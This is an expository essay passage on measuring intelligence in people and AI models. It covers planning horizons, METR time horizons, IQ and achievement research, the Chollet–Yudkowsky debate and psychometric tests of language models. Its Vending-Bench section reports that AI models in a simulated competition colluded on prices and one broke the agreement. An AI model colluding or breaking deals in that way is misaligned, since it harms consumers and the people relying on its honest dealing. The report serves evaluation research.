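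The slide also favors acting early, because every reward is half what it would have been a round earlier. This is equivalent to a γ of one half. An agent that alternates between climbing and sliding from the start earns 1/3 in total, while one that rests for the first round and then alternates earns about 0.20. Limiting the total reward therefore builds the preference for early rewards into each environment instead of removing it.

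No environment in the sum can give 0.9 points a round forever, but the two agents' game can be scaled down for any number of rounds. If a game of n rounds gives at most 1/n points per round, the steady agent always scores 0.9, while the exploring agent scores 0.36 when n is 100 and 0.936 when n is 1,000. Universal intelligence includes all these games and weights them by simplicity, so nobody has to choose a single length. The steady agent has an advantage in this example, because it can lead by as much as 0.7 in a short game, while the exploring agent can never lead by more than 0.1 in a long one.

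The real world doesn't limit anyone's total reward. Legg and Hutter's separate goal system could impose a limit, for example by discounting, but then somebody has to choose the discount for any environment meant to resemble the real world.

### Dates in the other definitions

Optimization power also depends on when an observer looks at the outcome. Suppose a farmer borrows money to plant walnut trees, and her finances would be equally likely to end up in any of eight states if she didn't plan. After a year she has saplings and a debt, the second-worst state, so she scores about 0.2 bits. After fifteen years she is in the best state and scores 3 bits.

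The base measure also changes with time. A roast left alone will probably still be hot five minutes after it leaves the oven, but almost certainly not two hours later. A hot roast therefore counts for more bits if the observer arrives later. She could avoid choosing a moment by ranking whole histories, but she would still have to decide where a history ends.

If intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimization, time counts as a resource, so the farmer's apparent efficiency depends on how the observer measures time. The farmer spends most of the fifteen years waiting, and looks inefficient compared with a neighbour who grows potatoes if the observer counts all those years. The farmer may look better if she counts only the hours each of them worked.

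Bostrom's definition includes planning but doesn't specify how far ahead an agent must plan. A dinner-party host who cares only about tonight can plan the evening extremely well. His lack of interest in tomorrow is part of his final goal, like the indifference to future Tuesdays of the man in Parfit's example. But if the host cares how his guests will get home and forgets to check when the last train leaves, he has planned badly.

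An IQ battery hardly tests planning ahead. People solve most items in seconds or a few minutes. Some items need several steps of reasoning, but none requires the person to give up points now to get more later, as the slide does.

### Patience in people

Psychologists measure how far ahead people look by offering them a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. They call the tendency to prefer the smaller, sooner reward *delay discounting*. *Why Delaying Gratification is Smart*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives the example of $1,000 now or $4,000 in ten years. Waiting is like earning about 15 per cent a year. Someone who finds the two offers equally attractive has a γ of about 0.87 per year, and so an effective horizon of about eight years.

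People who do better on intelligence tests tend to discount the future less, even though these choices look like a matter of motivation rather than ability. Shamosh and Gray (2008) found this by pooling earlier research in *Delay discounting and intelligence*. To find out why, Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues, in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, gave 103 adults tests of discounting, intelligence and working memory, and scanned their brains during a memory task. They reported that the link involves the anterior prefrontal cortex, a region at the very front of the brain.

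One plausible explanation is that people with better working memory find it easier to keep a present reward and a distant one in mind while comparing them. But we can't tell from a correlation how much of a person's patience is skill and how much is preference.

Impatience isn't always a mistake. Someone who can't pay this month's rent has good reason to take the $1,000, and so does someone who doubts that the $4,000 will ever arrive. A ninety-year-old may not care much about having money in ten years. On a goal-achievement definition, none of them is less intelligent for refusing to wait.

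In other cases, impatience is a failure of skill. A person might take the $1,000 because she doesn't realise how good a return of 15 per cent is. If she changes her mind when she sees the calculation, she had misjudged the arithmetic. She might also fail to imagine what she will need in ten years, or decide to save and then spend the money anyway.

Preference reversals are a common sign of trouble. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the 30 days have passed, they want to switch to the $100. Geometric discounting never produces this pattern, because each day's delay reduces the value by the same proportion. Someone who foresees the switch can rule it out in advance, as Parfit's man could with his operation. A test that offers each choice only once can't distinguish this person from someone who has never noticed the problem.

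### METR's time horizon

AI researchers use the phrase "time horizon" for something quite different. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
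2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

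Suppose a model's curve predicts 80 per cent success on half-hour tasks, 50 per cent on two-hour tasks and 20 per cent on eight-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is two hours, and its 80 per cent horizon is half an hour.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates:

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
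| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

By May 2026 the figure for the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, was about 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that unreliable with the same set of tasks, and newer estimates come from extrapolation. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used an index of general capability to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

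None of these figures measures how far ahead a model plans. A 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model considers consequences 12 hours ahead, or even that it works for 12 hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Proofreading a long book takes a person days but rarely requires thinking beyond the next few sentences, while someone who plants an acorn for its timber is thinking more than a century ahead during a task that takes a minute.

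Task length is still connected to how far ahead an agent plans, because METR leaves out long jobs that split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers earlier attempts. This takes memory, recovery from mistakes and probably some planning ahead, but the score doesn't measure these abilities separately.

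### How solid the figures are

METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit was. When METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were at least eight hours long, but it had timed people on only 5 of those, and the other lengths were estimates.

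*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so leaving them out makes a task look shorter than it is. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

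The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

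Some critics doubt that the measure is worth much. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent is a low standard of success and that the tasks cover only software. The first objection matters to anyone relying on a model. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would, if it failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, and Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview's as 4 hours. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

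Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people, that they weren't a representative sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from ordinary work: they don't involve other agents, few of them require careful use of a limited resource, and a mistake has severe consequences in very few of them. IQ tests leave out much the same things, so a longer time horizon is only partial evidence that a model can achieve goals in the world.

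METR has started to add less tidy tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

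### Tasks from real work

AI companies have begun to publish their agents' success rates on their own employees' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight. The kind of work also made a big difference. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of the time at launching them.

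Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do in practice. By his calculation, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's measurements give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

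The figures "nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks" and "16 minutes" are compatible, although the first sounds much more impressive. An S-shaped curve through OpenAI's two success rates for October crosses 50 per cent at a little over two hours and 80 per cent at about 15 minutes. The curve is shallow, so a small change in the required success rate changes the horizon a lot. This probably means many short tasks at OpenAI are difficult for reasons that have little to do with length, such as unclear instructions.

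The human times aren't quite comparable either. METR's professionals are new to each task, and someone who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. A job that METR counts as two hours could take an experienced employee as little as 12 minutes. This explains part of Naam's gap, but it is too small to account for a factor of 33 or 41.

### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. It has to handle many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its score is the average of five runs.

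In a competitive version, three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices when they learned they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

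Running a vending machine business for a year is much closer to achieving a goal than taking an IQ test is, because the model has to manage money and deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. But the model doesn't necessarily have to plan a year ahead. A manager who reorders drinks whenever the machine is nearly empty only has to think as far as the next delivery, and could carry on like that for decades. A model can fail by losing track of its orders, which is a problem of reliability rather than foresight.

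The simulation also ends on a fixed date. To finish with the highest balance, a model should spend the last week buying only stock it can sell in time. It also has little reason to keep a price agreement that week, because its rivals have only a few days left to retaliate. A real shopkeeper who did the same would run short of stock and face angry competitors, because the business would continue after that week.

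## How well IQ predicts achievement among people

IQ tests don't include tasks like running a business, but their scores might still predict who would run one well. If people who do well on the test questions also tend to do well elsewhere, the scores can indirectly measure much that the tests leave out. Psychologists have studied this for about a century, so the data are fairly good, at least for outcomes that schools, employers and tax offices record.

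Researchers usually report the link between IQ and achievement as a correlation. Squaring the correlation gives the *variance explained*, the share of the variation in people's achievement that is associated with differences in their IQ. The table shows what four correlations mean, assuming that IQ and achievement both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Average result at an IQ of 130 | Chance that the higher scorer of two people does better |
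|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | at the mean | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.4 standard deviations above | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.6 standard deviations above | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 standard deviation above | 67% |

A correlation of 0.5 is strong by the standards of social science, but people with identical IQs would still have results about 87 per cent as spread out as everyone's. The word "explained" is slightly misleading, since a correlation doesn't show what caused what.

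### Education, occupation and income

In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze published a meta-analysis pooling the results of studies that tested people when they were young and recorded their careers at least three years later. After he corrected for measurement error, IQ correlated at 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. When he kept only samples tested before age 19 and followed past age 29, the correlations with occupational status and income rose to 0.45 and 0.23. The meta-analysis also appears in his 2015 dissertation, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*.

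The correlation between IQ and income depends heavily on the age at which income is measured. It was close to zero for people in their early twenties and 0.27 for people in their early thirties, presumably because many high scorers are still studying in their early twenties and don't yet earn what they later will.

Clever children also tend to have educated, well-off parents, so IQ might only be a marker of a good start in life. An index of the parents' education, occupation and possessions predicted success nearly as well as IQ did, with correlations of 0.55 for the child's later education, 0.38 for occupation and 0.18 for income. But studies find that IQ still makes a difference among people from similar families, and that family makes a difference among people with similar IQs, so Strenze concludes that both matter.

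Strenze also discusses the less familiar possibility that a high score itself helps people get ahead. American colleges select applicants partly by the SAT and ACT, admissions tests that correlate strongly with IQ tests. A high scorer would then get the better education and the better job even if the ability behind the score helped with neither. He knew of only one published study that had tested this idea statistically, so nobody can say how much of the 0.56 comes from this selection.

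Borghans (2016) found that grades and achievement tests generally predict life outcomes better than "pure" intelligence tests because they also reflect personality traits, such as diligence, that matter in their own right. Strenze's figures for grades don't fit this very well. Grades predicted education about as well as IQ did, but they were somewhat worse at predicting occupation and barely predicted income, with a correlation of 0.09.

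A single IQ score also leaves out differences in specific abilities. *More than general intelligence* reports that people in the same occupation are most alike in general intelligence (g), but are also alike in more specific abilities. Among men, occupations differed about 80 per cent as much in technical ability as in g, with mechanics and engineers scoring high in technical ability and lawyers and religious workers scoring low.

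These findings don't quite measure intelligence defined as achieving one's own goals, because Strenze counts as success what a society generally considers desirable. A talented mathematician who becomes a village priest, as he wanted, lowers the correlation between IQ and income even though he achieved his goal. In Strenze's collection of meta-analyses, IQ correlated much more weakly with outcomes closer to people's own aims, such as success in negotiation (0.07) and happiness (0.05). The negotiation figure comes from only 862 people, and happiness depends on much besides skill, so IQ may still matter for getting what one wants. Even so, these results show that IQ's correlation of 0.56 with years of schooling can't be taken as a general figure for how well it predicts achieving goals.

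### Job performance and range restriction

For a long time, psychologists reported that mental ability correlated more strongly with doing a job well than with getting one. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put its correlation with job performance at 0.51 in 1998. Much of that figure came from a statistical correction that other psychologists now think was too large.

Suppose that IQ correlates at 0.5 with performance among all the applicants for a job. If the employer hires the half with the highest IQs, the correlation among the people hired will be only about 0.33. This effect is called *range restriction*. Each extra IQ point still goes with the same average gain in performance, but the people hired differ less in IQ, so effort, experience and luck account for a larger share of the differences in their performance.

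A researcher who has data only on employees can correct for the effect if she knows how widely the applicants' scores varied. Most studies don't report this, so meta-analysts took the information from the minority that did and applied it to the rest. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues objected, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, that those studies were unusual. They tested applicants, and the employer then used the scores to decide whom to hire. Many other studies tested existing staff, whom the employer had hired in some other way.

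Picking the top half of applicants by IQ cuts the standard deviation of their IQs from 15 points to about 9, but picking the top half by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with IQ cuts it only to about 14. Sackett and colleagues found no common selection method that correlates with mental ability much more strongly than 0.5. When applicants are selected by such methods, the correction should usually be under 10 per cent. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had used the old corrections in their own research and taught them to their students. Their revised estimate for mental ability was 0.31, and structured interviews replaced it at the top of the ranking.

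*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) lowered the estimate again. It pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. If 0.22 is right, the higher scorer of two applicants will be the better worker about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent under the 1998 estimate.

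*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenges the advice not to correct studies of existing staff for their narrower spread of IQs, and other critics complain that the averages combine simple jobs with complex ones. Hiring can also weaken the correlation between IQ and performance in a way that this correction doesn't fully reverse. Suppose that among applicants IQ correlates at 0.5 with performance, and the interview correlates at 0.5 with IQ and 0.4 with performance. Applicants who pass the interview with a low IQ probably have other strengths, so among the people hired the correlation between IQ and performance drops to about 0.43. Adjusting for the narrower spread raises it only to 0.46. The true figure may therefore be somewhat above 0.22, but an effect of this size wouldn't bring it back to 0.51.

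### Tests of rational thinking

IQ might predict achievement only moderately because some clever people think badly when it matters. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak argue that IQ tests largely fail to measure *rational thinking*, meaning forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Choosing actions this way is close to Bostrom's instrumental rationality.

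In an experiment that Stanovich and West published in 2008, American students read about a car that was far more likely than an ordinary family car to kill people in other vehicles. About 78 per cent wanted to ban the car from American roads when it was German, but only about 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with high SAT scores were as biased towards their own side as students with low ones. Several other biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, also had almost no correlation with ability.

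Other errors are more closely related to ability. Many people accept the argument "all living things need water, roses need water, so roses are living things" because its conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, since one of the same form about cars and petrol can have true premises and a false conclusion. Ability correlates with performance on problems like this at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Stanovich and his colleagues attribute the contrast to whether people notice that they need to reason. People can easily tell that the logic problem requires reasoning. A student who sees only one version of the question about the car gets no hint that she would have answered the other version differently, so she doesn't use her reasoning ability.

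They later combined twenty subtests into a single test of rational thinking, described in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), which takes up to about three hours. Total scores correlated at about 0.7 with a measure of mental ability. Critics, including the psychologist Stuart Ritchie, replied that a test which overlaps so heavily with g looks rather like another IQ test. The comparison is fair, because the overlap is about as large as a new WAIS-5 subtest would have with the existing ones.

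Weak correlations between IQ and single biases can add up to a strong correlation with the whole test because each bias score contains a lot of noise, which averages out over many subtests. If each of twenty subtests correlated at 0.35 with IQ and at 0.2 with each of the others, their total would correlate with IQ at about 0.71. Both sides are therefore partly right. IQ predicts a person's general level of rational thinking quite well, but it is a very weak predictor of whether she will favour her own side. That bias is a serious weakness in anyone who has to judge whether her own plan is working. Even the full test consists of questions that somebody else has thought of.

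### Chollet's argument from extreme IQs

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet used human IQs to argue against the idea that an AI could improve itself until it far outstripped people. He reasoned that if the brain alone determined how well somebody solves problems, people with extraordinary IQs would solve seemingly unsolvable problems and take over the world, which they don't. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes at length a passage in which he accepts that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed in life than someone with an IQ of 70, but says there is no evidence that 170 is better than 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, 124, about the same as many mediocre scientists. Chollet concluded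 that people are held back by their circumstances, chiefly the state of the civilisation around them, and that the same would be true of an AI.

The claim that IQ stops mattering above some level has found little support wherever people have been able to test it. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Most outcomes in education, work, health and social life improved steadily with ability, with no threshold above which more ability stopped helping. However, a bell curve would put about 1,100 of those people above 130 and almost certainly none above 170. Chollet is right that there is no evidence of an advantage at 170, but that is because there is hardly any evidence about people who score that high.

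Studies disagree about whether ability keeps rising with pay among top earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a test for military service. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. In very similar Finnish data, Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no plateau, and ability rose faster near the top. He calls the difference a mystery. Even in Finland, the average score of the top 1 per cent of earners was only at about the 80th percentile.

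These curves show how able high earners are. When Terviö instead examined how much people earn at each level of ability, earnings rose with ability across the whole range. Even a modest correlation can mean a large difference in the odds of a rare outcome. Terviö cites research on patents in which about 7 per cent of the men with the highest score on a test based on Raven's matrices became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

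Feynman and Watson are weak evidence of a plateau, for a similar reason. On a bell curve, about 45,000 people have an IQ in the 120s for every person with an IQ of 170 or more. Even if each person at 170 or above were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, people in the 120s would still make about 45 great discoveries for every one made by the higher group. People with extreme IQs could also fail to run the world without there being a plateau. With a steady correlation of 0.5 between IQ and achievement, someone at 170 would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in achievement, or in roughly the top 1 per cent, which amounts to a distinguished career.

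### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's response to the claim about extreme IQs, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?", but puts more weight on how little those men differed from other people.

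Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. It can't have contained much new machinery either, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes. If a mental mechanism needed ten parts and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to build on. So complex mechanisms have to be nearly universal in a species. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model that have the same engine and slightly different ornaments.

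He then asks why the argument wouldn't apply to other species. Even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days from the rules alone and surpassed every human player. Not even von Neumann could have reinvented the whole game alone and beaten the masters. At least in Go, the best human performance didn't show how well the game could be played.

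His more careful argument is that von Neumann's career hardly helps us tell whether a mind a hundred times the size of von Neumann's, running a million times faster, could achieve enormous things. Even if such a mind could, von Neumann himself would have been no more impressive than he was.

### Data from one species

Range restriction also applies to humans as a species. Everyone who has ever taken an IQ test had a human brain, a human lifespan and about sixteen waking hours a day, and nearly all of them shared the results of their thinking by talking and writing. People barely differ in the size or speed of their minds, so studies of people could not reveal the effect of either, even if it were enormous. A correlation of 0.2 between IQ and income therefore doesn't show that intelligence in a wider sense has little effect on income.

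But an employer's correction won't work here, because it requires knowing the spread of scores among all the applicants and assumes that the relationship found among the people hired continues in a straight line outside that group. Nobody knows how widely possible minds vary, or what the relationship looks like beyond the human range. Yudkowsky successfully uses the narrow human range to show that Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow, but it isn't evidence for his own conclusion.

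Yudkowsky's argument relies on chimpanzees and AlphaGo Zero, and neither example is as clear-cut as he makes it sound. People differ from chimpanzees in brainpower, but also in having language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Chollet stresses that a clever human raised in the jungle wouldn't build a rocket either. Yudkowsky replies that civilisation taught itself, so something about human minds must have made it possible. That seems right, but it took a great many minds and a very long time, so the comparison doesn't show what one exceptional mind could do in a year. AlphaGo Zero did work alone and fast, but it had the complete rules of its world and could play millions of games at almost no cost. Few goals outside games offer those conditions.

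The data also come only from people living within human institutions. IQ predicts success partly because able people can enrol at universities, sign contracts and get promotions. A machine with the same ability might have none of these options, or might have others that no person has, such as copying itself. Its ability might also be of a different kind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common assumption that all minds, human or not, can be placed on a single scale from less to more intelligent. The correlations between people's test scores give some support to such a scale for people, but extending it to machines requires a separate argument.

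The human data support the claim that, in Western societies over the past century, people with higher IQ scores tended to get further in education and work, and that this held as far up the scale as researchers had enough people to study. They also support the claim that most of the differences between people's careers are associated with factors other than IQ. To conclude from these data that a machine far above the human range would achieve its goals, one has to assume that the trend continues beyond that range and that the machine's ability is the kind that produced it. Chollet reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that whatever limited von Neumann would limit the machine just as much.

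Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about how much human thinking limits AI research. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but whose computers ran at normal speed, and guessed that progress might be fifty times faster. IQ scores can't settle this, because nobody who has taken an IQ test thinks even twice as fast as other people in every respect, let alone a thousand times.

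## Giving the same tests to people and machines

The human data come from one kind of mind, so researchers have also given people and machines the same test. Some give machines IQ tests. Others turn a definition like Legg and Hutter's into a practical test and give it to people.

### Psychometric AI

IQ tests for machines are almost as old as AI. In 1964 Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed a field based on such tests, called Psychometric AI. *AI Evaluation* (2014) recounts that they wanted to build machines that perform at least solidly on every established, validated test of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. They also defined an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all such tests.

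The word "all" is meant to rule out a machine that can do only one kind of puzzle. Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) replies that a computer could still pass by combining separate algorithms for shapes, number series, verbal analogies and poems. Adding more tests to prevent this brings back the question of what to test for. Chollet objects that developers can work out the general solution to the tasks themselves and write it into the program, as Evans did.

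Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe demonstrated the problem in the same year as the proposal, with a program of only about 960 lines of code, described in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003). According to *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), it scored at or slightly above the human average of 100 on all but three of twelve tests. The scores are rough, because some of the questions came from popular books and websites, and it's unclear whether anyone had normed those tests carefully. But the argument holds even if the program deserved 85 rather than 100, because it could only answer test questions, and we would expect a person who scored 85 to be able to do much more.

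In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged programmers to have a computer take a new test battery that he and his colleagues would write, which would give it a real IQ. Because the questions would be new, programmers couldn't prepare for particular items. He doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, answered that Sanghi and Dowe's program had in effect taken up the challenge eight years before Detterman issued it.

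The 2015 study gave the verbal part of a Wechsler test for young children to ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts. The questions included "Why do we shake hands?" ConceptNet's overall score was average for a four-year-old. It scored highest on vocabulary and on explaining how two things are alike, and much lower on questions about everyday situations, which most four-year-olds answer more easily. The researchers therefore didn't conclude that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal ability.

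### Language models on the Wechsler scale

Language models can take most of an adult IQ test without special programming for each subtest. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) gave leading models three of the four parts of the WAIS-IV, the edition before the current one. The researchers turned the verbal and working memory questions into written prompts, and gave the visual questions only to models that could process images. Because the models can't handle physical blocks, the researchers used Figure Weights as a substitute subtest to calculate a visual score.

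| Part of the test | Typical result | Equivalent IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 99.5th percentile or higher | 139 or more |
| Verbal comprehension | 98th percentile or higher | 131 or more |
| Perceptual reasoning | 0.1st to 10th percentile | 54 to 81 |

Averaging these scores into a single IQ, a little above 100, would be misleading. If working memory and perceptual reasoning scores correlate at 0.6 among people, only about one person in 130,000 would show a 58-point gap in this direction, from 139 down to 81. An examiner who saw that gap in a person would suspect poor eyesight or a brain injury before reporting an average.

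The working memory result is also less impressive than it looks. A person hears the digits once and has to remember them, while a model given them in a prompt can refer back to them while it works on the answer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which adapted a test of spatial working memory for language models, acknowledges a similar change. In the original task, people have to remember where they have already looked. The adapted version supplies that history, so it tests how well a model uses the information but not whether it can retain it.

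### Equal scores and unequal ability

Comparing human and machine scores on a test would be legitimate if the test had what psychologists call *measurement invariance*. A test has this property across two groups if people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each item right, whichever group they belong to. A vocabulary test containing "fortnight" lacks it for British and American people, because Americans rarely use the word and so are less likely to know it than British people with equally good verbal ability.

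To check for invariance, psychologists first see whether the subtests cluster the same way in both groups. They then check whether each subtest reflects the underlying ability equally strongly in both, and whether people of equal ability get equal scores on it regardless of group. A difference between the groups' averages is good evidence of a difference in ability only if the test passes all three checks. If one item fails, they can drop it and keep the rest.

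With machines, the problem is likely to affect far more than one item. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) warns that tests built for humans may be neither reliable nor valid for AI systems, even ones trained on huge amounts of human data. For example, human test batteries include processing speed because quick people tend to reason well, but a pocket calculator is quick and can't reason. The checks are also harder to apply to machines because they compare groups, and a single model isn't a group. Researchers could test hundreds of models, but they'd then have to decide which models make up the relevant population.

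Test questions in the training data cause a separate problem. Suppose a model can work out 30 of Raven's sixty matrices and has memorised the answers to half of the others. It scores 45, the same as a person who worked out 45. On sixty new puzzles of equal difficulty, the person would still get about 45 and the model about 30. A small change to familiar questions can reveal this gap. The 2026 evaluation cites research in which language models failed simple letter patterns when the researchers modified the alphabet. A person who understands "move two letters along" can apply it to any alphabet.

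Neither passing a test question nor failing a changed version of it proves whether a model has the ability being tested. People also reason worse with unfamiliar material, so to interpret a drop in a model's score, a tester needs to know how much people's scores fall with the same change.

### A general factor across models

Researchers can compare models with one another instead of with people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor summarised much of the pattern, as g does for people. Larger models scored higher on this factor, though the gains shrank as size increased.

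A general factor in models' test scores doesn't show that they have the same general intelligence as people. The factor would also appear if some developers spent more on computing and data, because extra training tends to improve many skills at once. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites Ilić and Gignac among those who found that models' capabilities are highly correlated with the computing used in training. Many models are also modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned.

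The factor is still useful for ranking models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. These scores are not based on human norms, although they resemble IQs. Epoch estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so the scale describes how models compare on tests that other models have taken.

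### The 2025 definition of AGI

To set a fixed human standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), Hendrycks and colleagues define it as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the main hierarchical model of human abilities, and gave each a weight of 10 per cent. A grader uses example questions and existing benchmarks to judge how much of each ability a system has.

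| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for visual reasoning, which includes picking out the same shape after a rotation. It also couldn't remember a new acquaintance's name from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia.

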